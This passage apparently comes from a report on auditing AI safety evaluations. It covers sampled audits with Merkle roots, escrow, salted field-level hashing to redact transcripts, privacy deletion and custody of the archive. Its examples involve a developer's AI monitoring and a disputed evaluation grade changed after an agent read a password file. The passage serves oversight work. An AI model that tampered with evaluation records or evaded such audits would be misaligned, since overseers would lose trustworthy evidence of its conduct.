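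Supporters of auditing can partly answer this by pointing out that auditors can see records a company would not publish. If Anthropic had been able to share only what it was willing to publish, METR would not have seen the withheld examples of Anthropic's monitoring or the private estimate near two. Demanding full publication might lead a company to share less, or to stop writing down its doubts.

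Cotra accepts that evaluators have limited time and that companies need some redactions. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but omitted its prompts and code. The disagreement is partly about what should happen by default, which depends largely on the claim being checked.

An auditor can settle whether the office company ran 200 tests, changed one grade and stayed within its stated limit, and a trustworthy yes or no would be enough for most readers. A private verdict is much less suited to judging whether the company's monitoring is good enough or what several ambiguous measurements mean together. The November assessment involved this kind of judgment, so its redactions did more damage than redactions to a simple count would have done.

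### Ways to check without publishing

Auditors can read the records on the developer's premises, which keeps dangerous material on site and lets them ask an engineer about an odd entry straight away. But if they use the developer's computers, the developer may see every search and learn which problem they suspect. They also can't take away copies to support their findings later. One remedy is to record the hash of every file they read and keep their sealed notes on site. A second auditor could then ask for exactly the same files.

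An auditor can read a random sample of the records instead of the whole archive. Before the auditor chooses the sample, the company publishes a Merkle root, a hash computed from all the records, so it can't alter the selected records afterwards without being detected.

Suppose ten of the 200 transcripts contain a violation that the judge missed. An auditor who reads 50 at random has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If only one transcript contains a missed violation, the chance is 25%. If the company refuses to show three of the 50, the auditor should report 47 read and three refused, and not draw replacements.

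In escrow, an independent party holds a copy of the records and releases it only under agreed conditions. Companies that depend on another firm's software already use escrow for its source code, in case the supplier goes out of business. An evaluator's contract could allow release if a regulator asked for the records, if the developer disputed the auditor's findings, or if the developer closed. Someone should test the deposit when it arrives to make sure any encrypted files can be opened.

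### Hiding one field of run 137

An ordinary hash of a complete transcript no longer matches if anyone blacks out a single word. To avoid this, the harness can add a different random number, called a salt, to each field of the record and hash each field separately. It then hashes the list of field hashes to get one hash for the whole record, and sends that hash to the auditor on the day of the run.

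Suppose the company later wants to share the record of run 137 without revealing the contents of the settings file. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Field | Value | Hash | What the auditor receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run number | 137 | 4f2a | Value and salt |
| Tool call | Open the settings file | 91c7 | Value and salt |
| Tool result | Contents of the file, including a password | d03e | Hash only |
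| Final message | The backup works | 2b68 | Value and salt |
| Grade | Pass, changed from violation | a75d | Value and salt |

The auditor hashes each of the four visible values with its salt and uses the supplied hash, d03e, for the hidden field. Hashing these five hashes together in order should give the record hash that the auditor received on the day of the run. If the company had since removed the words "changed from violation", the last field would no longer hash to a75d and the record hash would not match. Replacing the hidden field's hash would also cause a mismatch.

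The salt stops people from guessing hidden values. Without one, anyone could work out a hidden four-digit staff number by hashing all 10,000 possible numbers and seeing which one matched. With a random 16-byte salt, there are far too many combinations to try. Each field needs its own salt because the company has to reveal the salts of the visible fields, and a shared salt would let people guess the hidden ones. Mobile driving licences already use this method, which lets people prove their age without revealing their address.

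The auditor still can't tell what the hidden field contains. This is a serious gap in run 137 because the disputed grade depends partly on what the agent saw in that file. If the harness had stored the password as a separate field, the company could have hidden the password alone. The evaluator has to decide how to divide the fields before the run, because splitting one later changes its hash.

A company could also hide embarrassing material and call it sensitive. To guard against this, the auditor can choose some hidden fields at random and read them on site. With the salt, the auditor can confirm that this text is the text from the original run. The published record should show how many fields the company hid and the reason for each.

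### Deleting personal data without losing the run

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. People can also ask an organisation to erase data about them, with exceptions such as data it needs to meet a legal duty or defend a legal claim. The possibility that an auditor might one day want someone's messages would be a weak reason to keep them forever. A developer would have a better case if it tied each record to a particular safety claim, limited access to it and set a date for reviewing whether it was still necessary.

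Developers should delete as few fields as they can. An auditor could still read the tool calls and check the grade if the office company deleted only a customer's name from a run. But if the company deleted one of its 192 clean runs entirely, an auditor who assumed the worst would have to count it as a possible violation, and the claim of "fewer than 2%" would no longer hold.

If a company hashes each name in a record with a separate salt, it can later delete the name and salt but keep the hash, and the rest of the record will still match the original. It must delete the salt because anyone who had it could test a list of likely names against the hash. Until it does, the company should treat the hash as personal data too.

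Backups make deletion harder, since copies may survive on tapes or distant servers. A company can encrypt each person's data with a separate key and later destroy that key, which leaves every encrypted copy unreadable. If the company hashed the encrypted file, an auditor can still confirm that nobody has altered it. But destroying the key does not affect readable copies. For example, the judge's prompt may contain the same name as the transcript, and an analyst may have saved both in a spreadsheet.

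Someone could also destroy evidence by deleting a single encryption key, which would make thousands of transcripts unreadable, and then blame privacy law. The company should therefore require a second person outside the evaluation team to approve each deletion, and should log the affected fields, the date and the legal reason. An auditor can then check whether the deletions follow the stated policy or cluster around bad results.

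### Who should hold the archive?

A developer needs its own readable copy to investigate faults and answer questions. But if that is the only copy, the people with the most to lose from a bad finding control the evidence for it. They can delay access, choose what to show or lose a damaging file. An outsider who holds a hash of a transcript could detect that it had changed, but could not recover the original. Even an honest developer may close, change owners or retire the system that reads its old logs.

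Giving the archive to the evaluator solves some of these problems but creates others. METR (2026) reports that it has outside experts, tests its security at least once a year, and periodically reviews who has access. A small nonprofit that held readable records from several developers would still be a very attractive target for attackers. An evaluator that needs a developer's cooperation for its next project may also hesitate to use the archive against that developer.

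A government archive would have stronger legal backing, but developers might reasonably worry that officials would use dangerous or commercial material for other purposes. A commercial escrow firm could store the files without understanding them, though it would probably depend on the developer for its fees.

The best compromise is probably an independent archive that stores encrypted copies it can't read. The developer, the auditor and an independent trustee would each hold one of three parts of the key, and opening a file would take any two. A thief who broke into the archive would get only unreadable data, and the auditor could not read trade secrets alone. If the auditor and the trustee agreed that the contract's conditions had been met, they could open the files even if the developer objected or had destroyed its part of the key.

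This would be too expensive for everything a large developer logs. Most of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched in 2026 probably supported no published claim. The archive could hold the full records of every evaluation that a safety case cites, and one Merkle root for each day's remaining transcripts. If one of those transcripts later became important, the developer would have to supply it, but an auditor could check it against that day's root.
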